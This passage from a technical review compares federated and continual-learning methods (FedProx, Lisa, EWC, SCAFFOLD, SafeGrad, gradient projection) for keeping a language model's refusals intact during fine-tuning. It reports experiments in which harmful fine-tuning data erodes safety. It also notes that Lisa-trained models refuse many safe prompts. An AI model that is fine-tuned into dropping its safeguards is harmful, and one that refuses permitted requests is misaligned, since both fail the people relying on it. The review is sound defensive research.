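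In the original one-weight example, the clients' losses are 2w² and ½(w − 10)², and the shared optimum is 2. If each client trains until its weight stops changing, the shared model settles at 5 with no penalty, 3.85 with ρ = 1 and 2.41 with ρ = 10. It doesn't reach the optimum at any finite ρ. A strong penalty also makes the model move less in each round, so it needs more rounds.

The theoretical guarantee for FedProx doesn't cover our two clients. Li and colleagues prove that the average loss falls in each round if ρ is large enough and the clients aren't too different, as measured by B. They also require B to be less than the square root of the number of clients in the round. With one safety client, one user client and a safety gradient of zero, B is exactly √2 at the aligned checkpoint, so this condition fails before training starts. The conditions are sufficient rather than necessary,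 so FedProx may still lower the average loss.

The theory also doesn't show that the penalty speeds up training. Karimireddy and colleagues find the same convergence rate for FedProx and FedAvg when G = 0 and the gradients have no noise. Li and colleagues themselves say that their rates don't improve on distributed SGD without local steps. A later analysis, *On Convergence of FedProx* (2022), was meant to remove the dissimilarity assumption because it is so restrictive.

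Experiments comparing FedProx with FedAvg have had mixed results. Li and colleagues report that FedProx raised test accuracy by 22 percentage points on average in very uneven networks, but part of the gain came from using the unfinished work of slow devices, which FedAvg discarded. *Federated Learning Based on Dynamic Regularization* (Acar, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) tested both methods on image classification. FedProx needed 930 rounds to reach a target accuracy on one unevenly divided dataset, while FedAvg needed 863. On another, FedProx needed 882 rounds and FedAvg needed 959.

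These comparisons concern how quickly methods reach the shared optimum. But a provider that wants to preserve refusals might be happy with a penalty that stops the model well short of the user's optimum.

### Lisa: alternating between safety data and user data

The clearest application of this idea to safety is *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started with simple alternation, in which the model trains on safety data for K_1 steps, then on user data for K_2 steps, and repeats the cycle. They worked mainly with a Llama2-7B model they had aligned themselves and with SST-2, a task in which the model labels film reviews as positive or negative. They mixed openly harmful examples into the user data and measured a harmful score, the share of responses to 1,000 harmful requests that a moderation model flagged as unsafe.

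With 10% harmful data, alternating between safety data and user data helped much only when the safety data got a large share of the steps. The harmful score was 37.3 with 900 safety steps and 100 user steps per cycle, 46.0 with an equal split, and 48.4 with 100 safety steps and 900 user steps. With no safety steps it was 51.6. Safety steps take computing time without teaching the user's task, so a provider would prefer to run few of them.

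Huang and colleagues measured drift as the distance between the weights at the ends of consecutive phases. Drift was smallest with 900 safety steps, where the combined gradient of the two losses also fell almost to zero. They suspected that excess drift caused the poor results at other splits. But changing the split also changes how much safety training the model gets, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of drift.

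Federated theory suggests a more specific explanation. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) showed in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* that when clients take different numbers of local steps, FedAvg converges to the optimum of the wrong objective. Something similar happens when clients take turns. Training with small steps split 100/900 between f_S and f_U roughly minimises 0.1 f_S + 0.9 f_U, which puts the model near 6.9 instead of 2 in the one-weight example.

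Lisa adds a proximal term to both phases. Starting from w_t, each cycle goes as follows:

1. Take K_1 steps on f_S(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w_t‖², and call the result w̃.
2. Take K_2 steps on f_U(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w̃‖², and call the result w_{t+1}.

The reference is always the last switching point, so it moves during training. If each phase runs until it converges, the number of steps in each phase no longer matters, and the two losses count equally again.

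The convergence theorem requires ρ > L, where L is the largest curvature of the losses (β in earlier sections). As ρ falls towards L, the bound becomes infinite. Under this and some technical assumptions, the following quantity tends to zero:

‖∇f_S(w̃) + ∇f_U(w)‖

This result is weaker than it looks, because the two gradients are taken at different weights, one at the end of each phase. In the one-weight example, where L is 4, setting ρ = 5 leads the weight to eventually alternate between 1.72 after each safety phase and 3.10 after each user phase. The gradients at those points are 6.9 and −6.9, which add up to zero, consistent with the theorem, but the weight never settles at 2. Each cycle ends with the user phase, so the finished model has the less safe weight, 3.10.

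The theorem also assumes that every phase reaches the exact minimum of its penalised loss. The experiments used ρ = 1, while the sharpest curvature of a seven-billion-parameter model is probably much greater than 1. The theorem explains why a proximal term might help, but the evidence that it does comes from the experiments.

### How much the penalty contributes

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% were harmful. Each cycle of Lisa consisted of 100 steps on safety data and 900 on user data. The averages in the table are over all five ratios.

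| Method | Harmful score, no harmful data | Harmful score, 30% harmful data | Average harmful score | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.6 | 53.6 | 48.28 | 95.32% |
| Alternation alone | 34.3 | 50.6 | 46.12 | 95.18% |
| Lisa | 34.9 | 43.6 | 39.58 | 94.75% |
| Proximal term alone | 31.4 | 34.1 | 32.46 | 87.02% |

Most of the safety gain clearly comes from the proximal term. Alternation alone lowered the average by about 2 points, and adding the proximal term lowered it by another 6.5 with almost no loss of accuracy. Using the proximal term without any safety data gave the safest model, but its accuracy was nearly 8 points lower than Lisa's.

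However, these results provide almost no evidence about benign fine-tuning, because there was no erosion for Lisa to prevent. The aligned model's safety training was poor to begin with, giving it a harmful score of about 34 before it saw any user data, and the first column shows that harmless film reviews barely changed that score. A test with 100 Alpaca examples selected to do harm has the same limitation. Plain fine-tuning raised the score from 33.9 to 34.6, a difference of seven responses, and Lisa left it at 33.9.

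Huang and colleagues also varied ρ with 10% harmful data and the same 100/900 split:

| ρ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score | 49.0 | 50.0 | 47.4 | 41.7 | 40.9 | 37.1 | 36.3 |
| Task accuracy | 95.41% | 95.87% | 96.33% | 95.87% | 95.07% | 94.61% | 94.50% |

This comparison is better evidence about drift than the earlier one because the amount of safety data stays the same. Larger values of ρ reduced both the drift and the harmful score. Raising ρ from 0 to 10 lowered the harmful score by 12.7 points and accuracy by less than one point, so the default of 1 looks too low for this task.

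Labelling reviews as positive or negative is easy, though, and probably doesn't require the weights to move far. School maths problems (GSM8K) were harder to learn under the penalty. With Llama2-7B, Lisa lowered the harmful score from 52.3 to 36.8 but also reduced accuracy from 22.1% to 17.9%. Accuracy fell from 6.6% to 2.4% with the smaller OPT-2.7B but, surprisingly, rose from 24.3% to 28.0% with Mistral-7B.

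The maths task also shows why Lisa's moving reference matters. With the proximal term alone, which holds the model near its starting weights, accuracy was 4.2%, about the same as for a model trained only on safety data (4.3%). The fixed penalty kept the model from learning anything useful. Under Lisa, the weights can still move far over many cycles, as long as each phase moves them only a little.

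### Lisa as a baseline in later work

Lisa's results vary widely in later studies that compare it with newer defences. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested it on Gemma-3-4B with 100 safety examples. Lisa's harmful score was 13.1 when 5% of the user's data was harmful and 44.5 when 25% was. Averaged over five proportions of harmful data, Lisa scored 32.84, compared with 49.36 for plain fine-tuning and 4.02 for SafeGrad, which edits conflicting gradients. Mixing the safety examples into the user's data, a much simpler method, scored 22.84, which was better than Lisa.

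The schedule might be partly to blame. I calculate from the reported settings that each run lasted about 1,000 steps, or one cycle of Lisa's default schedule. If Yi and colleagues kept that default, the model trained on all its safety data first and then on user data for the rest of the run.

Lisa did far better in *Unforgotten Safety*, which used a Llama2-7B model with stronger safety training. The table shows attack success rates after fine-tuning with 10% harmful data, averaged over three sets of harmful requests. The last column shows how often Lisa's model refused safe prompts that look harmful.

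| User task | Plain fine-tuning | Safety examples mixed in | Lisa | Safe prompts refused, Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 76.7% | 5.8% | 1.8% | 18.0% |
| Film reviews | 78.3% | 6.4% | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Python code | 86.9% | 7.2% | 1.2% | 23.5% |

After plain fine-tuning, the models refused at most 1.3% of the safe prompts. Some of Lisa's apparent safety therefore comes from refusing too much, which the original harmful scores couldn't measure. DER, another method that replays safety data, had a similar problem, so the safety data may contribute more to it than the penalty does.

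The same study has the best evidence on benign data. Fine-tuning on only harmless maths problems gave an attack success rate of 66.0%, and Lisa reduced this to zero. Accuracy on the maths problems was 19.6% with Lisa, compared with 24.8% for plain fine-tuning. So Lisa can stop benign data from eroding safety, at least in this model. But the study doesn't test alternation without the proximal term, which may have added little, since mixing in safety examples already works well against harmful data.

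### Penalties that take account of curvature

FedProx and Lisa penalise movement equally in every direction. Continual learning has an older method that doesn't. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which in our notation minimises

f_U(w) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (w_i − w_{0,i})²

The sum is over individual weights, F_i is the diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix for weight i, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Changing a weight is penalized more if that weight matters more to the old task. With λ = 1, the penalty is the earlier forecast of damage, ½dᵀFd, without the off-diagonal entries of F. EWC therefore trains on the user's loss plus an estimate of the rise in safety loss.

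Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits whose pixels they had shuffled differently for each task. With an equal penalty on every weight, the network forgot less of the first task but couldn't learn the second properly. With EWC, it learned the second task and still remembered the first. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, a replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also found much less forgetting than with plain training, and slightly slower learning of new tasks.

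FedCurv is the federated version, from Shoham, Avidor and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Forgetting in Federated Learning on Non-IID Data*. Each client j sends out its trained weights w_j and its Fisher diagonal F_j, and client i then minimises

f_i(w) + λ Σ_{j≠i} (w − w_j)ᵀ diag(F_j) (w − w_j)

The penalty stands in for the losses of the clients whose data client i can't see. Shoham and colleagues divided handwritten digits very unevenly among 96 simulated devices, with 50 passes through the local data per round. FedCurv reached 90% accuracy in 9 rounds, FedProx in 22 and FedAvg in 30. Reaching 95% took FedCurv 38 rounds, FedAvg 76 and FedProx 140. FedProx's penalty, which applies equally to all weights, helped early on but slowed later progress.

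If the safety client trains once and only the user client trains afterwards, FedCurv becomes EWC. The developer of an open-weight model could publish the Fisher diagonal, which has one number per weight, and anyone fine-tuning the model could apply the penalty without access to the developer's safety data.

### Did EWC fail in Lisa's tests?

Huang and colleagues include a baseline called EWC, but the appendix describes it as a penalty on ‖w − w_0‖², with no Fisher matrix. As described, it penalizes changes to all weights equally, relative to a fixed reference, so its average harmful score of 42.94 and task accuracy of only 18.23% are not strong evidence against curvature weighting.

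That makes it nearly the same as Lisa's proximal term alone, which reached 87.02% accuracy and a harmful score of 32.46. Their results shouldn't differ so much unless the penalty strength or another implementation detail differs. An overly strong penalty can't be the whole explanation. It could lower accuracy by preventing learning, but it should also have kept the harmful score near its starting value of 34. The score instead rose to 38.3 on clean data and 46.5 with 30% harmful data, so the result shouldn't count as a test of EWC.

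*Unforgotten Safety* did use the Fisher matrix, and found a very different pattern after benign fine-tuning of Llama2-7B:

| User task | Attack success, plain | Attack success, EWC | Task score, plain | Task score, EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 66.0% | 44.8% | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Film reviews | 6.2% | 1.6% | 95.4% | 92.2% |
| Python code | 46.4% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 8.5% |

EWC kept accuracy at 92.2% on film reviews, the task Huang and colleagues used. On maths, the model learned the task but lost much of its safety, while on code it kept its safety but did not learn the task. The penalty seems to have been too weak for maths and too strong for code, as we might expect if both used the same λ.

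Bach and colleagues tested EWC on newer models over a sequence of four benign tasks. The average attack success rate fell from 36.7% to 17.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 16.6% to 14.1% for Qwen3-4B, and from 44.2% to 40.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Average task accuracy stayed within a point of plain fine-tuning for all three models. On HarmBench, a broader set of attacks, the rate for Llama rose from 27.8% to 31.0%, though this is within the variation between runs. Bach and colleagues argue that EWC protects the weights that matter for tasks, which may not be the ones that matter for alignment. If so, the choice of data for estimating the Fisher matrix F is crucial, and estimating it from refusals might preserve safety better.

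Penalising changes in a model's activations may preserve safety more reliably than penalising changes in its weights. *Unforgotten Safety* also tested learning without forgetting (LwF), which penalises changes in the model's last hidden layer on the user's own examples and needs no safety data during fine-tuning. After benign fine-tuning, attack success was between 2.1% and 4.3% on all three tasks. On maths problems, it stayed at 2.7% with 10% harmful data but rose to 55.6% with 20%. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that constraining weights or activations alone is not enough, so it combines the two. The experiment by Lu and colleagues, in which a model became harmful while its weights stayed close to the aligned checkpoint, supports at least the claim about weights.

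### When an equal penalty is wasteful

The safety loss seems to be sharp in only a few directions, so a penalty that is equal in all directions may block many harmless weight changes. The two-weight example shows when this matters. Dataset A pushed the weights along the flat axis of the safety loss, B along the sharp axis, and C along both.

Suppose a provider doesn't know which dataset it will get, and sets the penalty so that training on B raises the safety loss by at most 0.5. This requires ρ = 9 for an equal penalty and λ = 0.09 for EWC. The table shows the results after training converges. "Learned" is the reduction in user loss as a share of the reduction without a penalty.

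| | A: learned | A: rise in safety loss | B: learned | B: rise in safety loss | C: learned | C: rise in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% | 0.5 | 100% | 50 | 100% | 23.1 |
| Equal penalty | 19% | 0.005 | 19% | 0.5 | 14% | 0.006 |
| EWC | 99% | 0.42 | 19% | 0.5 | 78% | 0.55 |

The equal penalty almost stops the model from learning A, even though learning A would have been harmless. EWC lets the model learn A almost completely and C fairly well. The two penalties give identical results for B because everything the user wants lies along the sharp axis, so no choice of weighting can avoid the trade-off.

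If the provider could tune the penalty for each dataset, an equal penalty with ρ = 0.09 would match EWC exactly on A. On C, EWC would still do better after tuning. An equal penalty that holds the rise in safety loss to 0.55 lets the model learn 54% of the task, compared with 78% under EWC. Equal penalties are therefore most wasteful when one setting has to serve many users, or when a dataset pulls the model in both sharp and flat directions.

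Real models may not offer savings this large. EWC uses only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, so the sharp directions have to line up with individual weights. If we rotate the axes of the example by 45 degrees, the safety curvature becomes

H_S = [[50.5, 49.5], [49.5, 50.5]]

The loss is still a hundred times sharper in one direction than in the other, but both diagonal entries are 50.5, so EWC penalizes changes to both coordinates equally. Kim and colleagues found that freezing a tenth of the coordinates protected safety much better after they rotated the coordinates, which suggests that this problem is real.

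The findings of Ponkshe and colleagues also limit what curvature weighting can achieve. If ordinary tasks need the same directions as safety, most user datasets will be more like B than A. The Fisher matrix can also misrepresent how much protection a model needs. After extra safety training, EWC with a fixed λ would protect the most sensitive directions of Guo and colleagues' Llama model about a hundred times less strongly than before, even though benign fine-tuning still did nearly as much damage.

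### Penalties that change during training

Acar and colleagues object to FedProx because its clients would leave the shared optimum even if they started there. In the original one-weight example with ρ = 1, the two clients start a round at the shared optimum, w = 2, and move to 0.4 and 6, for an average of 3.2.

Their alternative, FedDyn, adds a linear term that changes every round. Client i minimises

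f_i(w) − ∇f_i(w_i) · w + (α/2)‖w − w_t‖²

where w_i is the client's own result from its previous round and α is the strength of the penalty. If both clients were last at w = 2, the linear terms cancel their gradients exactly, so neither client moves, whatever the value of α. FedDyn needed 232 rounds in the image test where FedAvg needed 863 and FedProx 930.

For safety, this correction helps only if the safety client keeps participating. With linear terms in both phases, Lisa could settle at the shared optimum instead of oscillating around it. But if only the user client trains, the optimum is the user's own, and FedDyn would move the model all the way to w = 10, where the safety loss is 200. The bias that makes FedProx inaccurate in federated learning is useful when the safety client never returns, because a fixed penalty around the aligned checkpoint at w = 0 stops the model at w = 5 with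 ρ = 1 and at w = 1 with ρ = 9.

The linear terms in FedDyn resemble the prices in a primal–dual method, which turns a constraint into a penalty and adjusts its strength during training. A provider could set a limit c on the safety loss, train on f_U + λf_S, and update λ at intervals:

λ ← max(0, λ + s(f_S(w) − c))

where s is a step size. The penalty grows while the safety loss is above the limit and shrinks when it is below. With a limit of 0.5 in the two-weight example, λ ends at zero for dataset A, 0.09 for B and about 0.11 for C. This would avoid having to choose one strength for every user, which seems to have been EWC's problem with maths and code. It requires safety data throughout training, however, and Li and colleagues point out that the strong duality behind such methods isn't guaranteed for deep networks.

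## Do control variates and gradient projection preserve safety?

Control variates and gradient projection change the user's gradient itself, whereas a penalty pulls the weights back after the gradient has moved them. Control variates, which come from federated learning, add a stored estimate of what the other clients' gradients would contribute. Gradient projection removes the part of the user's gradient that would raise the safety loss.

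### How SCAFFOLD corrects each step

If communication cost nothing, every client could follow the average of all the clients' gradients at its current weights, and there would be no client drift. SCAFFOLD, the method that Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, imitates this ideal step using gradients stored from earlier rounds. Client i takes local steps of the form

w ← w − η[∇f_i(w) − c_i + c]

- **∇f_i(w)** is the client's own gradient at its current weights, usually estimated from a random batch.
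- **c_i** is the client's control variate, a stored estimate of its own gradient. Subtracting it removes most of what is peculiar to this client.
- **c** is the average of all the clients' control variates. Adding it puts back the direction that lowers the shared loss.

If the stored gradients are accurate, the first two terms nearly cancel and every client moves along c, even if its own data is unusual. The control variates can all start at zero, which makes the first round the same as FedAvg.

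After its local steps, each client updates c_i in one of two ways. It can compute the gradient at the shared weights with an extra pass over its data, or it can reuse the local steps. If K steps moved the client from w_t to w, then (w_t − w)/(Kη) is the average corrected gradient, and adding c_i − c recovers the average of the client's own gradients. The second option takes less computation, and Karimireddy and colleagues used it in all their experiments.

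For strongly convex losses, SCAFFOLD needs about this many rounds, again leaving out constants and logarithms:

R ≈ σ²/(μKSε) + β/μ + N/S

The bound doesn't depend on G or B, so the guarantee holds however much the clients differ. A similar result covers non-convex losses. But ordinary gradient descent has the same β/μ dependence, so the theorem shows only that local steps don't slow convergence. The theorem also requires a smaller learning rate when clients take more local steps.

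In the experiment with handwritten characters, SCAFFOLD needed 286 rounds and FedAvg needed 711 when the data were sorted and each client made ten passes per round. With shuffled data, they needed 7 and 6 rounds, respectively.

In *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients*, Mangold, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied SCAFFOLD with noisy gradients. For strongly convex losses, they proved that the number of gradients each client must compute falls in proportion to the number of clients, up to a limit. Earlier analyses had shown this only for quadratic losses or with a separate server step size. They also found that SCAFFOLD removes the error due to differences between clients but still settles slightly away from the shared optimum. To leading order, the remaining error is proportional to the learning rate and the gradient variance, divided by the number of clients, and it is zero for quadratic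 losses. They warn that SCAFFOLD may be unsuitable when gradients are very noisy. That is a concern here because fine-tuning often uses small batches, and averaging over two clients removes little of the noise.

### One safety client and one user client

The following analysis is original. With two clients, c is ½(c_S + c_U), where c_S and c_U are the stored safety and user gradients. The user client's steps become

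w ← w − η[∇f_U(w) + ½(c_S − c_U)]

Suppose both stored gradients are exact at the aligned checkpoint. Then c_U is g_U, and c_S is close to zero if safety training succeeded. The first corrected gradient is g_U − ½g_U = ½g_U. The correction halves the step without changing its direction, so dataset B in the two-weight example would still push the weights straight along the sharp axis. A provider could get the same effect by halving the learning rate. Adam rescales its steps, so it might largely undo even the halving.

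The correction starts to redirect training only after the weights have moved and c_S has been updated. After a movement d, the safety gradient is approximately g_S + H_S d, which opposes further movement in the directions where the safety loss has started to rise.

The one-weight example shows the difference. The weight starts at w = 0, and only the user client trains, taking three steps per round with a learning rate of 0.1. The safety client only supplies gradients. The table shows the safety loss.

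| Correction | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 43.9 | 75.1 | 200 |
| c_U refreshed every round, c_S left at its first value | 3.7 | 12.8 | 25.1 | 200 |
| Both refreshed every round | 3.7 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 8 |

The two corrected runs are identical in the first round. After that, an old safety gradient only delays the damage, while a fresh one stops the model at the shared optimum, w = 2. The safety loss there is 8 rather than zero because SCAFFOLD minimises the average of the two losses. A provider that wants a safer model has to give the safety client more weight.

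The safety gradient also has to be refreshed often enough. In this example, the run settles down with up to 15 steps between refreshes. With 16 or more, each stored correction overshoots and the weight swings ever more widely around the optimum. Dataset B allows only four steps at a learning rate of 0.01. (Full SCAFFOLD, where the safety client trains too and the server averages the results, is more stable in the one-weight case.)

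Hessian dissimilarity, δ, is useful here even though it was a poor forecast of damage. Karimireddy and colleagues show that the error in a SCAFFOLD step is roughly δ times the distance the client has moved since the last refresh. A stored safety gradient may therefore go out of date quickly when δ is large.

### When a stored safety gradient is worth having

SCAFFOLD makes sense for phones because they can't exchange gradients at every step. A provider that holds both the safety data and the user's data can compute both gradients at each step and follow their average, as in the joint training that Fernando and colleagues tested. SCAFFOLD would only approximate that update.

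Storing gradients could still save compute if an accurate safety gradient requires a pass over thousands of long responses. Refreshing it every ten steps would take a tenth of the compute needed to refresh it every step. But the provider could instead estimate the gradient at every step from a small random batch of safety examples. That estimate would be noisier but never out of date, so the saving from storage may be small.

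The case is stronger when the developer can't share its safety data. Someone fine-tuning an open-weight model could send the current weights to the developer at intervals and receive a safety gradient in return. This would be federated learning in the original sense, and with LoRA the files exchanged would be fairly small.

Publishing a single safety gradient with the model would not work, because that gradient is nearly zero at w_0. The developer would do better to publish the Fisher diagonal for use with EWC. The Fisher diagonal estimates H_S, which anyone can use to update the safety gradient as the weights move. If the safety client never returns, a curvature penalty therefore approximates an up-to-date control variate better than SCAFFOLD's old one does.

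### Two tests of SCAFFOLD on language models

No published study appears to have applied SCAFFOLD with safety data on one client and user data on another. Two studies have measured the safety of language models trained with SCAFFOLD, but in other settings.

In *Responsible Federated LLMs via Safety Filtering and Constitutional AI*, Noh and Baek (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on 20,000 examples, divided evenly among 20 clients. Of these examples, 30% had harmful responses. The table shows safety scores on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The scores are based on whether the model's responses contain certain phrases.

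| | FedAvg | SCAFFOLD |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| After federated fine-tuning | 72.5 | 72.7 |
| With a filter for harmful examples | 81.2 | 78.8 |
| With safety training at the server each round | 96.2 | 96.5 |

SCAFFOLD by itself made no difference to safety, but there was little difference between clients for it to correct. Every client had the same proportion of harmful data, so they moved in a similar direction and the average of their gradients was also harmful. SCAFFOLD brings clients closer to the shared objective, so it doesn't preserve safety when that objective is unsafe.

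The last row is more relevant to the two-client comparison because, in effect, a safety client returned every round. After each round, the server trained the shared model for 50 steps with constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers and then learns from the revisions. This recovered most of the lost safety under both FedAvg and SCAFFOLD, so including safety training in every round mattered far more than the choice of algorithm.

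*OpenFedLLM* (2024) used federated learning to make an unsafe model safer. Five clients trained an uncensored model on human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. The model refused 15.6% of AdvBench requests at the start, 39.0% after FedAvg, 44.8% after SCAFFOLD and only 19.2% after FedProx. SCAFFOLD's advantage over FedAvg is modest, and the experiment doesn't show whether SCAFFOLD would preserve refusals that a model already has. FedProx's penalty on weight movement slows the learning of refusals, just as it can slow their erosion.

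### Removing the conflicting part of the gradient

SafeGrad, the method from Yi and colleagues that outperformed Lisa in their tests, computes a fresh safety gradient at every step. Write u for the user gradient and s for the safety gradient at the current weights. If u · s is negative, the two conflict, and SafeGrad replaces u with

u′ = u − [(u · s) / ‖s‖²] s

The subtracted term is the part of u that lies along s. What remains is at right angles to s, so a small step along −u′ leaves the safety loss unchanged to first order. If the gradients don't conflict, u′ is simply u. The model then takes the step

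w ← w − η(u′ + ρs)

where ρ, which is 1 by default, is the weight on the safety gradient.

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples, most of them film reviews and the rest openly harmful, with 100 safety examples. The table shows the harmful scores.

| Harmful share of user data | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 53.8 |
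| Safety examples mixed in | 3.1 | 16.7 | 24.2 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

Mixing in safety examples works as well as SafeGrad when 5% of the data is harmful but gets much worse as that share rises, while SafeGrad hardly changes. SafeGrad lowered average accuracy on the reviews by less than a percentage point. On school maths problems, its accuracy was 66.2%, compared with 60.0% for plain fine-tuning. It used 3.8 times as much GPU memory-time as plain fine-tuning.

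It is hard to tell how much of this success comes from the projection, because SafeGrad also gets far more safety training than data mixing provides. SafeGrad computes a separate safety gradient at every step, whereas mixing 100 safety examples into 1,000 user examples puts only about one in each batch of ten. The ablations in the main text vary the safety loss, its weight and the number of safety examples, but they all keep the projection. A run with the same safety gradients and no projection would show how much the projection contributes.

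The experiments also provide little evidence about benign fine-tuning, since even the dataset with the fewest harmful examples contained 5%. Yi and colleagues did measure the cosine similarity between the two gradients on purely benign data. It was 0.02, compared with −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. When the cosine is positive, SafeGrad has no conflict to remove and becomes ordinary joint training on the two losses.

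### A safety gradient that starts at zero

SafeGrad's safety loss is the KL divergence between the original and current models' outputs on safety prompts, rather than the usual loss on a set of written refusals. The gradient of this KL divergence is exactly zero at w_0, however well or badly the developer trained the model to refuse. The projection formula would therefore divide zero by zero, and the first step uses only the user's gradient.

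This changes with the second step. After a first step d = −ηg_U, the safety gradient is about Fd, so its inner product with the user gradient is about

g_U · Fd = −η g_UᵀFg_U

The right-hand side is never positive, because F has no negative eigenvalues. With exact gradients, any dataset that pushes the weights in a direction that matters for safety will therefore conflict with the KL gradient from the second step onwards, even if it is benign. The strength of the conflict depends on g_UᵀFg_U, which the derivation at w_0 picked out as the best candidate for predicting early damage. (The measured cosine of 0.02 probably refers to the ordinary refusal loss, since the paper introduces the KL loss only afterwards.)

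The added term ρs is then about ρFd, which is the pull that EWC would exert if it could use the whole Fisher matrix instead of just the diagonal. SafeGrad responds to the curvature of the safety loss without computing a second derivative.

The choice of loss made a large difference when safety data were scarce. With only ten safety examples, the harmful score was 4.6 with the KL loss and 31.5 with the refusal loss. With 20 to 200 examples, the KL version scored between 3.5 and 3.9. Yi and colleagues explain that the refusal loss rewards only particular words, while the KL loss compares the probabilities of every possible next token. A second reason may be that the KL gradient at w_0 is zero for each example separately, so a small sample doesn't pull the model in an arbitrary direction. The refusal loss pulls it towards the exact wording of ten refusals, which the model can memorise.

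Projection can also be too strict, because the formula depends on the direction of s but not its length. On dataset A, the user and safety gradients point in exactly opposite directions after one small step along the flat axis. Projection then removes the entire user gradient and learning stops, whereas EWC let the model learn almost all of A with little loss of safety. Models with billions of weights have many more directions, so a user's gradient will seldom oppose the safety gradient so completely.

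### Do benign gradients conflict with safety?

SafeGrad's measurements suggest that conflict comes mainly from harmful data, but *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026; not the DataShield team) found that gradients for ordinary tasks are also often negatively correlated with safety gradients. It also found that safety gradients lie in a low-rank subspace, while those for ordinary tasks span a much broader one, and that a single example is enough to estimate the main safety direction. The paper's method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), removes the components of the user's gradient that conflict with the safety subspace. The paper reports that SPF maintained task performance and recovered nearly all of the original model's safety, even under adversarial fine-tuning.

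One example could plausibly cover many of the requests a model should refuse, because refusals resemble each other and SafeGrad needed only ten examples. It is less likely to cover requests that need a different kind of safe answer, such as careful medical advice.

Zhang and colleagues prove that SPF converges on the user's task while limiting safety drift. No method can fully do both on data like dataset B, where the task lies along the sharp axis.

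Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing*, found a clear conflict between lowering the user loss and preserving safety on benign data. They defined a contrastive safety loss as the loss on safe responses minus the loss on harmful responses to the same requests. When they fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca, the direction that lowered the user loss had a cosine similarity above 0.3 with the direction that raised the contrastive safety loss, in many layers and at several stages of training.

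The contrastive loss is the negative of the refusal margin defined earlier, which helps to explain the difference. Its gradient stays large in a well-aligned model, so it can reveal a conflict that does not show up in the near-zero gradient on refusals. Whether benign data "conflict" with safety therefore depends on which safety gradient researchers use, and a projection built on the wrong one may have nothing to remove. The user data may also matter, since Alpaca is known to erode refusals, whereas film reviews did little damage in Lisa's experiments.

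Wu and colleagues' method, safety-aware probing, adds small vectors to the activations in selected layers during training instead of projecting gradients. An inner step adjusts these vectors using the contrastive safety signal, and an outer step trains the weights on the user's data with the vectors in place. The idea is that ordinary training drifts in a harmful direction because the user loss is lower there, and training with the vectors in place should discourage such steps.

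Averaged over three models, the harmful score was 32.5% before fine-tuning, 37.4% after standard fine-tuning, 26.2% with safety examples mixed in and 23.1% with probing. The original models were not very safe, and standard fine-tuning raised the score by only about five points. Both defences lowered the score well below its starting value, so they must have added some safety beyond what the models already had. Probing scored about three points lower than simple mixing, but each training step took more compute.

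### Does projection miss the curvature?

Springer and colleagues argue that null-space projections, gradient filters and first-order constraints all "address only the initial snapshot" and do not account for the curvature behind their fourth-power law.

The objection holds for a single check at w_0. Dataset C would pass that check and still raise the safety loss by 23.1, because its path bends towards the sharp axis only later.

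It is weaker against methods that project every update. Null-space methods such as GuardSpace, from Zhang, Yang and colleagues, try to keep fine-tuning away from directions that affect safety. Suppose a provider identifies the sharp axis at w_0 and removes movement along it from every later step. The curvature of the user loss can then no longer bend the path along that axis, because the projection removes any such movement. Training on C raises the safety loss by only 0.5 and still achieves three-quarters of the possible reduction in user loss.

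A fixed projection fails when the sensitive directions change. One example is the curved valley from the earlier discussion of Springer and colleagues' proof, where the safety loss is 50(x + ¼y²)². At w_0 the safety loss is sensitive only to x, so a fixed projection holds x at zero. But the valley floor curves away from x = 0 as y grows. Training on C raises the safety loss by 3.1 with the fixed projection and by 2.5 with no projection. Guo and colleagues measured a large change in safety curvature during fine-tuning, which suggests that real models could have this problem.

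The natural fix is to recompute the projection during training, as SafeGrad does at every step. *SPARD* alternates between updates on the user's task and explicit safety projections based on a selected set of safe data. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) instead uses projection to protect general abilities during safety training, and recomputes its reference gradients periodically. In the curved valley, recomputing the projection at every step keeps the weights close to the valley floor. With very small steps, the model learns 96% of dataset C with almost no rise in safety loss.

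A short calculation shows why this works. After projection, the step has no first-order effect that raises the safety loss, so one step can raise it by at most ½βη²‖u′‖², where β is again the largest curvature. If ‖u′‖ never exceeds M, the total rise over K steps is at most

½βη²KM² = ½βηtM²

where t = Kη is the total amount of training. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps halves this bound. The damage under the fourth-power law depends on t and would stay the same. Curvature that a first-order method misses at one step appears in the safety gradient at the next, and what gets through in between can be made as small as the provider is willing to pay for.

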